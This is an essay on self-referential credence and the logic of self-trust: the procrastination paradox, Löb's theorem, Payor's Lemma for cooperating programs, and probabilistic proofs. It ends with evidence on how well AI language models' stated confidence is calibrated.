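Stern also shows that McGee's result follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose we could infer a general claim once we had proved all its instances. "Certain to every depth" would then obey the rules that Löb's theorem requires of "provable", so if the system proved "if x is certain to every depth, then x", it would also prove x. When x is "0 = 1", the system does prove this conditional, because a coherent reasoner is never certain of "0 = 1". The system would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

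RKσ doesn't allow that kind of inference, so it remains consistent. Every sentence it proves that doesn't contain 'P' is also true. Cieśliński and colleagues still regard its omega-inconsistency as "almost as bad as full inconsistency", because its theorems can't all be true of the ordinary natural numbers. They add that philosophers have long been sceptical about countable additivity for credences.

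"Almost as bad" seems right for a theory of credence, because RKσ's false theorems are about credences, which it was meant to describe. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, while RKσ's theorems about mathematics can still be reliable. RKσ also proves more about numbers than its background theory does, which RKf does not.

A reasoner can satisfy countable additivity without being subject to McGee's argument. For example, a reasoner that puts all its probability on the ordinary numbers, with some fixed interpretation of 'P', satisfies the Gaifman condition. McGee's argument applies once the reasoner must also be certain of the laws, certain that it is certain of them, and so on, as necessitation requires.

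### The procrastination paradox

A false belief about infinitely many cases can also affect what an agent does. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step, the agent can either press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

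The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. The agent can reason this way at every step, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who are always planning to do their work later.

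The argument works only if the agent trusts its later reasoning. An agent that relies on proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove that whatever ZFC proves is true, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. This limit on self-trust, which follows from Löb's theorem, is useful here, but the 2013 framework was an attempt to get around it.

#### With reflective oracles

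The paradox is easiest to follow with reflective oracles, which grew out of the 2013 framework. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability above p?" M may also consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5.

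Suppose there is one agent for each number 0, 1, 2, …. Each agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Let bᵢ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later one will press. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1. If bᵢ₊₁ is 1, it may press or not, since waiting seems to guarantee the full utility.

The program for "agent i or a later one presses" uses the oracle because checking every later agent in turn might never finish. It queries the oracle about the probability that either agent i presses or the corresponding program for agent i + 1 outputs 1. The oracle's answers give this probability one binary digit at a time. The program outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so its chance of outputting 1 equals the probability it queried. For example, 0.75 is 0.11 in binary, so the program would output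 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

Every bᵢ must be 1:

1. Suppose that bᵢ is below 1 for some i.
2. If agent i + 1 or a later one presses, then agent i or a later one presses. So bᵢ₊₁ is no greater than bᵢ, and is also below 1.
3. Agent i must therefore press, which makes bᵢ equal to 1. This contradicts the supposition.

Since every bᵢ is 1, no agent has to press. If none does, bᵢ only has to equal bᵢ₊₁, which holds when they are all 1. The oracle's answer about agent 0 relies on its answer about agent 1, which relies on its answer about agent 2, and so on forever, so each answer is consistent with the next even though they are all wrong.

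#### In the 2013 framework

Fallenstein and Soares report that the 2013 framework has the same problem "in almost the same form as proof-based systems". They cite a brief technical report by Fallenstein, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) also mentions.

We can derive a version of the paradox from outer reflection alone. Let all the agents share the credence function P, and let Fₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n presses if and only if P(Fₙ) is below 1. The diagonal lemma lets us write this rule in the reasoner's own language, using the symbol 'P'.

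Suppose P(Fₙ) is below 1 for some n. Fₙ₊₁ implies Fₙ, so P(Fₙ₊₁) is below 1 too. By outer reflection, the reasoner is certain that 'P'(Fₙ₊₁) < 1, and so is certain that agent n + 1 presses. It is then certain of Fₙ, which contradicts the supposition. So P(Fₙ) is 1 for every n, and nobody presses, which means this rule forces the procrastination that the oracle only allowed.

Some of these reasoners are certain, for each agent, that it will not press the button, but are also certain that some agent will. We can prove this by restricting the existence proof for outer reflection to functions with exactly these certainties. The set of these functions is still convex and compact, and there are nonstandard models in which all the certainties are true together. In such a model, the agent that presses the button has a nonstandard number.

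The problem also arises with a threshold below 1. Suppose agent n waits if P(Fₙ) is at least 0.99 and presses otherwise. If P(Fₙ) were below 0.99, then P(Fₙ₊₁) would be too, so the reasoner would be certain that agent n + 1 presses, and P(Fₙ) would be 1, a contradiction. So P(Fₙ) is always at least 0.99, and again nobody presses.

The reasoner knows each of its credences to any number of decimal places, yet it gives a credence of at least 0.99 to the false statement "somebody will press the button". This is a strong reason not to treat its error as harmless.

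### Getting the button pressed

The simplest remedy is a finite horizon. If everyone knows that agent 1,000 is the last, that agent has credence 0 that a later agent will press, so it presses. The earlier agents can rightly wait. A finite horizon therefore keeps both trust and truth, but only if there is a definite last agent. Being certain that some agent is the last isn't enough, because the reasoner could also be certain of each particular agent that that agent isn't the last.

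A second remedy keeps the infinite future but gives later events less weight. Suppose that pressing the button after k steps is worth 0.9ᵏ. If an agent waits, its position is worth 0.9 times the next agent's. If nobody ever presses, agent 0's position is therefore worth 0.9ᵏ times agent k's. No position is worth more than 1, so agent 0's is worth at most 0.9ᵏ for every k, and its value must be 0. An agent therefore does better by pressing at once, whereas without discounting each agent could pass on a promised utility of 1 forever.

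Discounting makes the agent choose correctly but doesn't remove its false certainty about L. It also restricts what the agent can care about. If we discount the far future this way, beyond some date it makes almost no difference whether civilisation ends or continues forever. Many people would not accept that as a description of their values.

We can also limit whom each agent may trust. A chain of trust is well-founded if it can't go on forever. For example, each agent could have a whole number and be allowed to trust only a successor with a lower number. An agent with the number 0 can't rely on a successor, so it presses. Fallenstein and Soares describe a version for theories, in which T₀ is ZFC and each later theory adds the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can justify handing over to a successor that uses T₆, but the chain reaches T₀ after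 seven handovers. The agent avoids false conclusions, but it can't justify an unlimited series of successors.

Fallenstein and Soares consider a different construction more promising, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true if they have the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to t" and a computer can check each case. One such statement is "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to t". An agent can use these theories to justify successors indefinitely.

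The restriction allows "the world is never destroyed" but excludes "the button will eventually get pressed", with good reason. If the first statement is false, it fails at some particular time, and a finite calculation can show this. No particular time can show that the second is false, so the agents can put off the test forever.

Discounting also helps here, because late events can change the total utility only slightly. We can therefore rewrite a comparison between two plans as a statement about what happens up to each time. Fallenstein and Soares use this to show that an agent can trust a successor's proof that one plan is at least as good as another, provided the utilities and discount factors are rational and computable. They still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

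Some people doubt that any of this needs solving, because no real agent can put a task off forever and many otherwise good methods of reasoning fail when the future is infinite. MIRI's *New report* says that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but that agents that do so are the best formal model available of abstract reasoning about successors. A person can see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it at some point. A formal framework that misses this may leave out part of how people reason, and the same gap could matter elsewhere.

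The doubt is reasonable for the button, which requires infinitely many agents, but less convincing for L, which involves only one reasoner at one time. The infinitely many cases for L are just the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a reasoner needs to generalise over those numbers even to believe that a program will never print a 2.

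## Using probability one in place of proof

The button-pressing agents acted on their certainty that somebody would press the button as if they had proved it. Many results about agents that reason about one another concern proof, and it would be useful to extend them to agents that are unsure about most things. The obvious method is to replace "provable" with "certain" or "very probable" throughout. Whether an argument still holds after this change depends on which properties of provability it uses.

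### Löb's theorem and its three conditions

Here □x means "the theory proves x". Löb's theorem says that if a theory proves "if □x, then x", it also proves x. The logician Graham Priest explains in an essay for Inference (2021) that Martin Löb proved the theorem in 1955 to answer a question from Leon Henkin. Henkin had asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, whereas Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability. The theory proves "if □H, then H", so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

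The theorem relies on three conditions:

1. If the theory proves x, it proves □x.
2. The theory proves "if □(if x then y) and □x, then □y".
3. The theory proves "if □x, then □□x".

Suppose that the theory proves "if □x, then x". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence J that is equivalent to "if □J, then x", and the proof runs as follows:

1. By conditions 1 and 2, the theory proves that if □J and □□J, then □x.
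2. By condition 3, □J implies □□J. So □J implies □x, and by our supposition it implies x.
3. The theory has now proved "if □J, then x", which is equivalent to J. So it proves J, and by condition 1 it proves □J.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give x.

This limits how far a system can trust a successor with the same axioms. Suppose an AI will let its successor carry out any plan that the successor proves safe. To justify this policy, the AI needs to know that if there is a proof that a plan is safe, then the plan is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for plans that it could prove safe itself.

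Priest points out that the same steps produce a paradox, named after Haskell Curry, if □ means "true". "If □x, then x" then seems obvious for every x, but accepting it would let us prove anything. The usual response is to restrict the principles about truth. Priest instead explores changing the logic so that y doesn't always follow from x and "if x, then y". Some theories of arithmetic with such a logic can prove every instance of "if □x, then x".

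### Which conditions credence breaks

□x now means "the reasoner is certain of x". RKf proves that "0 = 1" has credence 0, so it proves that □(0 = 1) is false. It therefore also proves "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem held for certainty, RKf would prove that 0 = 1.

RKf is consistent, so certainty cannot satisfy all three conditions. It satisfies the first, necessitation. It also satisfies the second, because a coherent reasoner that is certain of x and of "if x then y" is certain of y. The third must therefore fail. This is the introspection axiom, which we have already seen is inconsistent with RKf.

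If □x means "the credence in x is above 0.9", "0 = 1" is again a counterexample to Löb's theorem, but here the second condition already fails. Suppose a reasoner gives credence 0.82 to "x and y", 0.09 to "x but not y", and 0.09 to "neither x nor y". Its credence in x is 0.91, and so is its credence in "if x then y", which is false only in the second case. But its credence in y is only 0.82. In general, Abram Demski calculates in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) that credences above c in both x and "if x then y" guarantee only a credence above 2c − 1 in y. For c = 0.9 that bound is 0.8, and combining y with another premise held above 0.9 lowers it to 0.7.

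The third condition fails for this threshold too. Let V be a sentence that is true exactly when □V is false. If □V implied □□V, then V and "not V" would both have credence above 0.9 whenever □V held, which is impossible. RKf would therefore prove "not □V", and so V. By the first condition it would then also prove □V, which is a contradiction.

| Condition | "Provable" | "Certain", in RKf | "Credence above 0.9", in RKf |
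|---|---|---|---|
| If the system proves x, it proves □x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| □(if x then y) and □x imply □y | Yes | Yes | No |
| □x implies □□x | Yes | No | No |

According to Demski, Löb's theorem no longer blocks probabilistic self-trust, but the theorem's useful applications are lost too. Some kinds of self-trust are still unavailable, since a coherent reasoner can't safely accept "if I am certain of L, then L".

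### Cooperation between programs

The best-known of these applications is to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider programs that play the game once and can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

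Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Let A and B be the statements that the first and second program cooperate, so that A is equivalent to □B and B to □A. If "A and B" is provable, then so is each half, and both programs cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves "if □(A and B), then A and B". By Löb's theorem it proves "A and B", so each program can find a proof that the other cooperates.

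A simpler program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. FairBot doesn't need its opponent's code to match its own. It is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as everything it proves is true. Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources and uses it to show that such programs can cooperate.

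If we replace proof with credence above 0.9, two FairBots may fail to cooperate. A reasoner with outer reflection could have credence 1 in both A and B, and both programs would then cooperate. But it could also consistently have credence 0 in both, because it would then be certain that neither program's condition holds, and both programs would defect. Pairs of FairBots are like the "truth-tellers" discussed earlier, which also allow more than one credence.

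### Payor's Lemma

James Payor found a way to get cooperation without Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Payor's Lemma says that if a theory proves

if □(if □x, then x), then x,

it also proves x. The proof is short:

1. "If □x, then x" follows from x. So by conditions 1 and 2, the theory proves that □x implies □(if □x, then x).
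2. By assumption, □(if □x, then x) implies x. The theory therefore proves "if □x, then x".
3. By condition 1, it proves □(if □x, then x).
4. By assumption again, it proves x.

The proof doesn't use condition 3 or a self-referential sentence like J. Critch estimates that it makes the argument for group cooperation about a third as long as one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

To apply the lemma, let E be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch calls a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will. Each member's rule is to cooperate if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. If all members follow this rule, then □(if □E, then E) implies E, and the lemma gives a proof of E.

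One commenter on Critch's first post worried that this rule is too permissive. "If □E, then E" is also true when □E is false, so a member that could prove there was no proof of cooperation would cooperate anyway. The reply was that this can't happen, because a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove of any sentence that it is unprovable without also proving its own consistency, which it can't do.

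Another comment proves that a two-player version of the rule is unexploitable. Suppose program A cooperates exactly when □(if □A, then B), where B is the statement that its opponent cooperates. If A cooperates, by condition 3 there is a proof that its test succeeds, and so a proof that A cooperates. Conditions 2 and 3 then give a proof of B. This proof of unexploitability needs condition 3, which Payor's Lemma does not.

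### Demski's version for credences

Demski noticed that the proof of Payor's Lemma uses only a weak form of condition 2. The first step moves from □x to □(if □x, then x), and "if □x, then x" follows logically from x. A sentence is always at least as probable as anything that implies it, so this step never lowers the probability.

Let □x now mean that the credence in x is above some fixed number c between 0 and 1. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* assumes only two rules:

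- if the system proves x, it proves that x has credence 1;
- if the system proves "if x then y", it proves that the credence of x is no greater than that of y.

The first rule gives condition 1. The second gives what Demski calls weak distributivity, meaning that if the system *proves* "if x then y", it also proves "if □x, then □y". The four steps above remain valid without changes when weak distributivity replaces condition 2.

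Demski wasn't sure that the two rules remain consistent once we add the usual laws of probability. These laws add two axioms, one giving credence 0 to whatever the system refutes and one relating the credences of "x or y" and "x and y". The four axioms are consistent together, because they all follow from the laws of RKf, which is consistent.

This gives a result about cooperation. By the diagonal lemma, RKf's language contains a sentence E equivalent to □(if □E, then E), where □ means "credence above c". RKf therefore proves E. A group cooperates if its members follow the Payor rule and share credences that obey RKf's laws. The proof doesn't use the law that requires certainty about every mathematical truth, so a weaker system would be enough.

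### Where Kumar's argument goes wrong

In November 2023, before RKf was published, Yudhister Kumar tried to settle the consistency question in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* by deriving Demski's rules in the 2013 framework, which was already known to be consistent. Kumar assumed a "syntactic-probabilistic correspondence", meaning that a theory proves x if and only if P(x) = 1.

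L refutes this assumption, as we saw earlier. Demski, whose lemma Kumar was trying to support, pointed this out in a comment. Everything the base theory proves does have credence 1, but to derive both rules, Kumar's argument also needs the converse, that the base theory proves everything with credence 1.

To derive condition 1, Kumar starts from a theorem x, which has credence 1. By outer reflection, the reasoner is certain that 'P'(x) is above c, so it is certain of □x. These steps are correct, but Kumar then wrongly concludes that the theory proves □x. The base theory has no axioms about 'P', so we can read 'P' as giving every sentence credence 0, which makes □x false for every x. For example, the theory proves "0 = 0" but not □(0 = 0). The step therefore fails for every theorem, not only for strange sentences like L.

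The derivation of weak distributivity has the same fault and a second one. Suppose the theory proves "if x then y". If P(x) is above c, so is P(y), and the reasoner is certain of □y. If P(x) is below c, the reasoner is certain that □x is false. Either way, it is certain of "if □x, then □y". The second fault is that Kumar treats P(x) = c like P(x) below c, although the reasoner can't tell whether □x is true when P(x) is exactly c.

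Kumar's application to groups also has a gap. Kumar gives each agent its own credences and its own threshold, and argues that if the highest threshold is met, all the others are too. This is true if the agents share their credences, but otherwise one agent's credence of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that another's is above 0.6. We can fix this by reading □x as "every agent's credence in x is above that agent's threshold", which obeys the same rules.

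Kumar still stands by some of the post's core intuitions.

### Reading "provable" as "certain" throughout

A natural repair is to replace "the theory proves x" with "the reasoner is certain of x", while keeping □x for "the credence in x is above 0.9". Condition 1 then requires that if the reasoner is certain of x, it is certain that its credence in x is above 0.9. This follows from outer reflection. The threshold has to be below 1 because the reasoner is certain of L without being certain that its credence in L is 1.

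The repaired lemma should say that if the reasoner is certain of "if □(if □x, then x), then x", it is certain of x. Write Y for "if □x, then x". Because x implies Y, P(Y) is at least P(x). There are three cases:

- If P(x) is below 0.9, the reasoner is certain that □x is false, and so is certain of Y. It is then certain of □Y, and so of x, which is a contradiction.
- If P(x) is above 0.9, so is P(Y). The reasoner is then certain of □Y, and so of x, as the lemma requires.
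- If P(x) is exactly 0.9, P(Y) must be exactly 0.9 too. If it were higher, the reasoner would be certain of x.

The first case shows why Payor's rule works better than FairBot's for credences. Two FairBots could both defect because low credence in cooperation supported itself, but under Payor's rule low credence is impossible because it leads to certainty of cooperation. What the commenter worried about with a generous rule does happen here, because a reasoner can easily be certain that a credence is low, even though it can't prove that a sentence is unprovable.

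The third case is a real exception. The reasoner has credence 0.1 that x is false. Since x implies Y and the two have equal credence, the reasoner is certain that if x is false, Y is false too. In that case, □x must be true, because Y is false only if □x is true, and □Y must be false, because it would imply x. So the reasoner has credence 0.1 in "my credence in x is above 0.9, but my credence in Y is not", even though x implies Y, which means it suspects that its own credences are incoherent.

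The original framework allows this. We can restrict the existence proof for outer reflection to functions that give both sentences credence 0.9, and the proof still holds when x is the cooperation sentence E. Each program's test requires a credence above 0.9 in Y, so if the reasoner is one of these functions, every program fails the test and defects.

A reasoner that is certain of its own coherence can't have these suspicions, and the repaired lemma holds for it without exceptions. According to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, some such reasoners also satisfy outer reflection, although the post doesn't include the proof. This is compatible with the post's impossibility result, which concerns self-coherence together with inner reflection.

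### From certainty of cooperation to cooperation

The repaired lemma concludes that the reasoner is certain of E, which is weaker than concluding that E is true. But if the programs follow the Payor rule using these credences, E is also true. Because the reasoner is certain of E, it is also certain of "if □E, then E", so every program's test succeeds and every program cooperates.

This last step works because, under the Payor rule, the programs' certainty of a good outcome leads them to bring it about. The agents with the button were also certain of a good outcome, but they pressed only if they were *not* certain that somebody later would, so their certainty prevented it.

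Opponents that follow other rules can exploit the difference between certainty and truth. One such opponent cooperates unless the shared credence that it will cooperate is 1. The statement that it cooperates is L, which the reasoner is certain of but which is false, so the opponent defects. A program that cooperates whenever its credence in the other's cooperation is above 0.9 will cooperate and be exploited. So will one that follows the two-player Payor rule, because the reasoner is certain of L and therefore of "if □A, then L".

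In the proof-based version, the opponent cooperates unless there is a proof that it will. The statement that it cooperates is a version of Gödel's G, which is true but unprovable. The opponent therefore cooperates, and FairBot defects because it finds no proof. FairBot misses a chance for mutual cooperation but is not exploited.

An opponent that always defects shows how much an exact threshold can matter. Let A be the statement that a program with the Payor rule cooperates with this opponent, and B the statement that the opponent cooperates. Because B is false, "if □A, then B" is equivalent to "not □A", and A behaves like a liar sentence with a threshold of 0.9. As with the earlier liar sentences, any higher or lower credence would lead to a contradiction, so P(A) is exactly 0.9. A similar argument shows that the credence in "not □A" is also 0.9.

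The program's test requires a credence *above* 0.9, so it correctly defects. But if we change this to "at least 0.9" throughout the rule, the same argument gives the same credences, and the program cooperates with an opponent that always defects. For ordinary sentences, this difference wouldn't matter.

A commenter named dranorter considered a group of three somewhat unreliable agents, each of which cooperates only with some probability when its test succeeds. If each cooperates with probability at least 0.9, the probability that all three do is at least 0.7. If each cooperates with probability above two thirds, the probability that all three do is still above 0. Demski found this tolerance for unreliable agents interesting, but pointed out that the argument's conclusion is only about credence, so its link to what the agents actually do is looser. We should expect cooperation if the agents'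 estimates are any good.

### What Payor's Lemma might replace

Demski returned to the subject in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), which names the parts of the two results. "Belief" is □x, "reliability" is "if □x, then x", and "trust" is belief in reliability, □(if □x, then x). For provability, Löb's theorem makes trust equivalent to belief. This equivalence can't hold for credences, because a reasoner can be confident that its credence in x is accurate while giving x a low credence. Payor's Lemma avoids this problem by requiring a proof that trust in x implies x.

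Demski also finds cooperation based on Löb's theorem too fragile. Whether two agents cooperate can depend on which of two proof systems each one uses, even if both agents think it very likely that both systems are reliable. In that case, the choice of system shouldn't matter much.

The approach still lacks a general method for making decisions. "Cooperate" has a clear meaning in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in most situations an agent has to work out which joint outcome is worth aiming for. Demski suggests what a procedure based on Payor's Lemma might look like, but had not derived one for credences. A reply compares the lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others do. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and by the lemma, the project gets its money if everyone signs. Someone still has to judge whether the project is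 good, because the same reasoning would also bring about a bad outcome.

### When the error bound has a proof

Mathematicians have long used probability in place of proof to test whether a large number n is prime. A computer picks smaller numbers at random and checks whether each is a "witness", a number that can be used in a quick calculation to show that n is composite. A prime has no witnesses, but in 1980 Michael Rabin proved that if n is composite and greater than 4, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses.

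If n is composite, the chance that k random picks all miss the witnesses is therefore less than 1/4ᵏ, which is below one in a million for k = 10. The probability that n is composite after those picks also depends on our prior credence. If we started with a credence of only 1/1,000 that n was prime, the chance that n is composite could still be about 1 in 1,000 after ten picks without a witness. After twenty, it is less than one in a billion.

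This method avoids the difficulties with L because whether n is prime doesn't depend on anyone's credence, and because Rabin's theorem, which has an ordinary proof, limits how often the test can go wrong. Kumar's argument had no such theorem to connect certainty with truth.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, warns against calling a number that passes the test a "probable prime", as some mathematicians do. The term suggests they have proved that the number has some mathematical property, but passing a test is a fact about its history. We should say instead that the number is probably prime. Similarly, proving that cooperation has high credence does not prove cooperation.

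#### Should such evidence count as proof?

Mathematicians don't accept a successful probabilistic test as proof that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argues that they have no good epistemic reason, that is, none related to gaining knowledge, for rejecting it. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, ought to publish results confirmed by such tests.

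Fallis's main argument is that mathematicians already accept proofs that are less reliable than probabilistic ones. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, fills around 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians, and no one person has followed all of it. It almost certainly contains some invalid steps, even if experts could repair them. Mathematicians also accept incomplete proofs. Gödel only sketched the proof of the second incompleteness theorem, and nobody published a full version for decades.

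Easwaran grants all of this but thinks Fallis overlooked an advantage of deductive proofs. They are transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced by considering the steps, without trusting the author. With a report that twenty numbers failed to be witnesses, the reader must trust that the numbers were chosen at random, because a composite number can have many non-witnesses and a dishonest author could have searched for twenty of them. The reader could run the test again with new numbers, but would then be relying on the new run, not the published one.

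Transferability matters to a community, but Easwaran agrees that it is irrelevant to what a solitary mathematician should believe. In a reply, *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011), Fallis accepts that the community's goals matter but argues that they don't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, gives a reason that applies to individuals too. Suppose the balls in an urn are either all white or more than three quarters black. You draw many balls, putting each one back, and all are white. If you *know* that every ball is white, you also know the next ball won't be black. But most philosophers deny that you can know you will lose a lottery just because the odds are against you, and the next draw is a lottery of this kind. Likewise, if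 you knew from a random test that n is prime, you would also know that the next random number won't be a witness.

I think Hamami's argument is a good reason not to call the result knowledge, but not a reason to lower our credence that n is prime. Someone who only has to decide whether to rely on n being prime can reasonably do so after enough picks, but anyone who wants to publish a theorem owes readers an argument they can check.

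### Questions to ask of such an argument

When an argument puts certainty or high credence where a proof used to be, it is worth asking:

- Which of Löb's three conditions does it use, and do the credences in question satisfy them?
- Does it ever move from "the reasoner is certain of x" to "the theory proves x", or to x itself?
- How many uncertain premises does it combine, and what credence is left for the conclusion?
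- What happens if a credence is exactly at the threshold?
- Do all the agents share the same credences, or does one symbol stand for several different reasoners?
- Does the truth of the conclusion depend on anyone's credence in it, and if so, does a higher credence make it true or false?
- Is there a proof that limits how often the reasoner can be wrong, and can other people check it?

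## How far to trust an AI system that says it is certain

An AI system that writes "I am certain" may be making one of three claims. It may be making a claim about the world, such as that a contract expires in March, reporting that it believes this, or predicting its own behaviour, such as that it will check the date before it renews the contract. We can test the first claim against the contract, the second against what happens inside the system, and the third against what the system later does. A system can be more accurate about one kind of claim than another.

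It isn't obvious that theorems about ideal reasoners help us judge any of these claims.

### Why the theorems might matter

We can't rely on everything a system is certain of, even if its beliefs fit together and it reports them honestly. The reasoner in the 2013 draft is coherent, and an honest report of its credences would include complete certainty about L, which is false. More training or more computing power wouldn't help, because the mistake follows from coherence and outer reflection. The Kaplan-Montague result limits designers in a similar way. If a system's principles include factivity, they can't also require it to be certain of everything that follows from them.

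L may look too contrived to matter, but confidence can affect outcomes in quite ordinary machines. Suppose engineers connect a robot's motor to the robot's credence that the motor will run. The result depends on the wiring:

- If the motor runs whenever the credence is above 0.5, a credence of 1 makes itself true, and so does a credence of 0 in the sense that the motor then stays off.
- If the motor runs only when the credence is below 0.5, "the motor will run" behaves like π, and certainty is wrong either way.
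- If the motor runs unless the credence is exactly 1, the sentence behaves like L.

Under the first wiring, the robot can be certain and right, but it has no evidence favoring one credence over another, so its forecast is more like a decision. A perfect record of such forecasts shows that the robot does what it expects to do, but gives us no reason to think it does what we want.

Learning from experience doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the motor's chance of running is 0.5 when the robot's credence that it will run is 0.5, 0.8 when the credence is 0.6, and 0.2 when the credence is 0.4, and that the chance approaches 0 or 1 smoothly as the credence does. A credence of 0.5 is accurate, but if it drifts up to 0.6, the motor runs 80% of the time, so a robot that corrects its forecasts will keep raising its credence until it is almost certain the motor will run. If the credence drifts down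 first, the robot ends up almost certain the motor won't run. Its forecasts become accurate in both cases, and its recent record doesn't show that it could have become almost certain of the opposite.

A language model can be in a similar position. It produces text by continuing the text so far, so once it has written "I will refuse this request", that sentence is part of the input for what it writes next.

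### Why they might not

The theorems about L assume a coherent credence function, which language models don't seem to have. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a test with multiple-choice questions. Exactly one of four options is correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. When the researchers presented each answer as the user's, the average total was between roughly 135% and 243%, depending on how they measured confidence. When they presented it as the model's own, the average total was between roughly 198% and 315%. A coherent reasoner's credence in an answer wouldn't depend on who gave it, unless the source was evidence about whether the answer was correct.

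It is also unclear which number counts as the model's credence. We can ask a model to state its confidence in words, or we can look at the probabilities it gives to the possible next pieces of text. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models tested answered only 16% to 29% of hard ten-choice questions correctly, and their average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average confidence measured from the probabilities. If we don't know what P is, we can't say whether the system satisfies outer reflection.

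Finally, the errors differ in size. The ideal reasoner is wrong about its own credences by less than any positive rational number. If a real system is wrong by 25 points, we don't need a theorem about nonstandard numbers to explain the error.

These are good reasons not to use the theorems to predict the mistakes of present systems. But a system that doesn't meet the theorems' assumptions also loses their guarantees. For example, nothing guarantees accurate self-reports from a system whose confidence in four exclusive options adds up to 300%. The theorems show what even a system with none of the ordinary faults would lack. We need experiments to find out how serious those faults are.

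### Answers given with near-total confidence

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. If it makes claims with 100% confidence and even one is false, it is miscalibrated. Few studies measure accuracy at exactly 100% confidence, because they usually group together all answers given with 90% confidence or more. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten confidence categories, and the highest, "Almost certain", covers 0.9 to 1.0. The results below are therefore about near-certainty, not strict certainty.

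In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about a made-up collection of financial documents, three times each. Each question required combining facts from several linked look-ups. In one condition the models had only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to search the full collection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence group, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

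The table also includes two results from *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). The decision models it tested return a probability for each option.

| Model | Questions | Answers at 90% or more | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial, relevant documents only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
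| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial, full collection | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial, relevant documents only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial, full collection | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| JEV | Medical | 877 | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Solar Decide | Medical | 1,017 | 97.9% | 89.2% |

JEV and Solar Decide were almost equally confident, but Solar Decide was wrong roughly six times as often. We couldn't have told from their confidence alone which one was wrong more often.

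The financial results probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Sánchez found that the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because a date or an amount of money was in an unexpected format. Across the full collection, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of the answers marked wrong. A provisional correction to the grading lowers that share to about half, which is still a lot of confident mistakes.

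Newer Claude models rarely claim to be nearly certain. In *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on changes in land visible in satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in only 1.9% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 4.8%. Both were right in all of those runs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was that confident in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. The Claude models' perfect scores come from few answers, since 1.9% is only about four for each pass Opus 5.5 made through the 226 questions.

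*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the person who wrote a text and counted their confident mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% and 0.4% of all their answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's confidence averaged 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time. The Claude models tended to be right more often than their stated confidence suggested.

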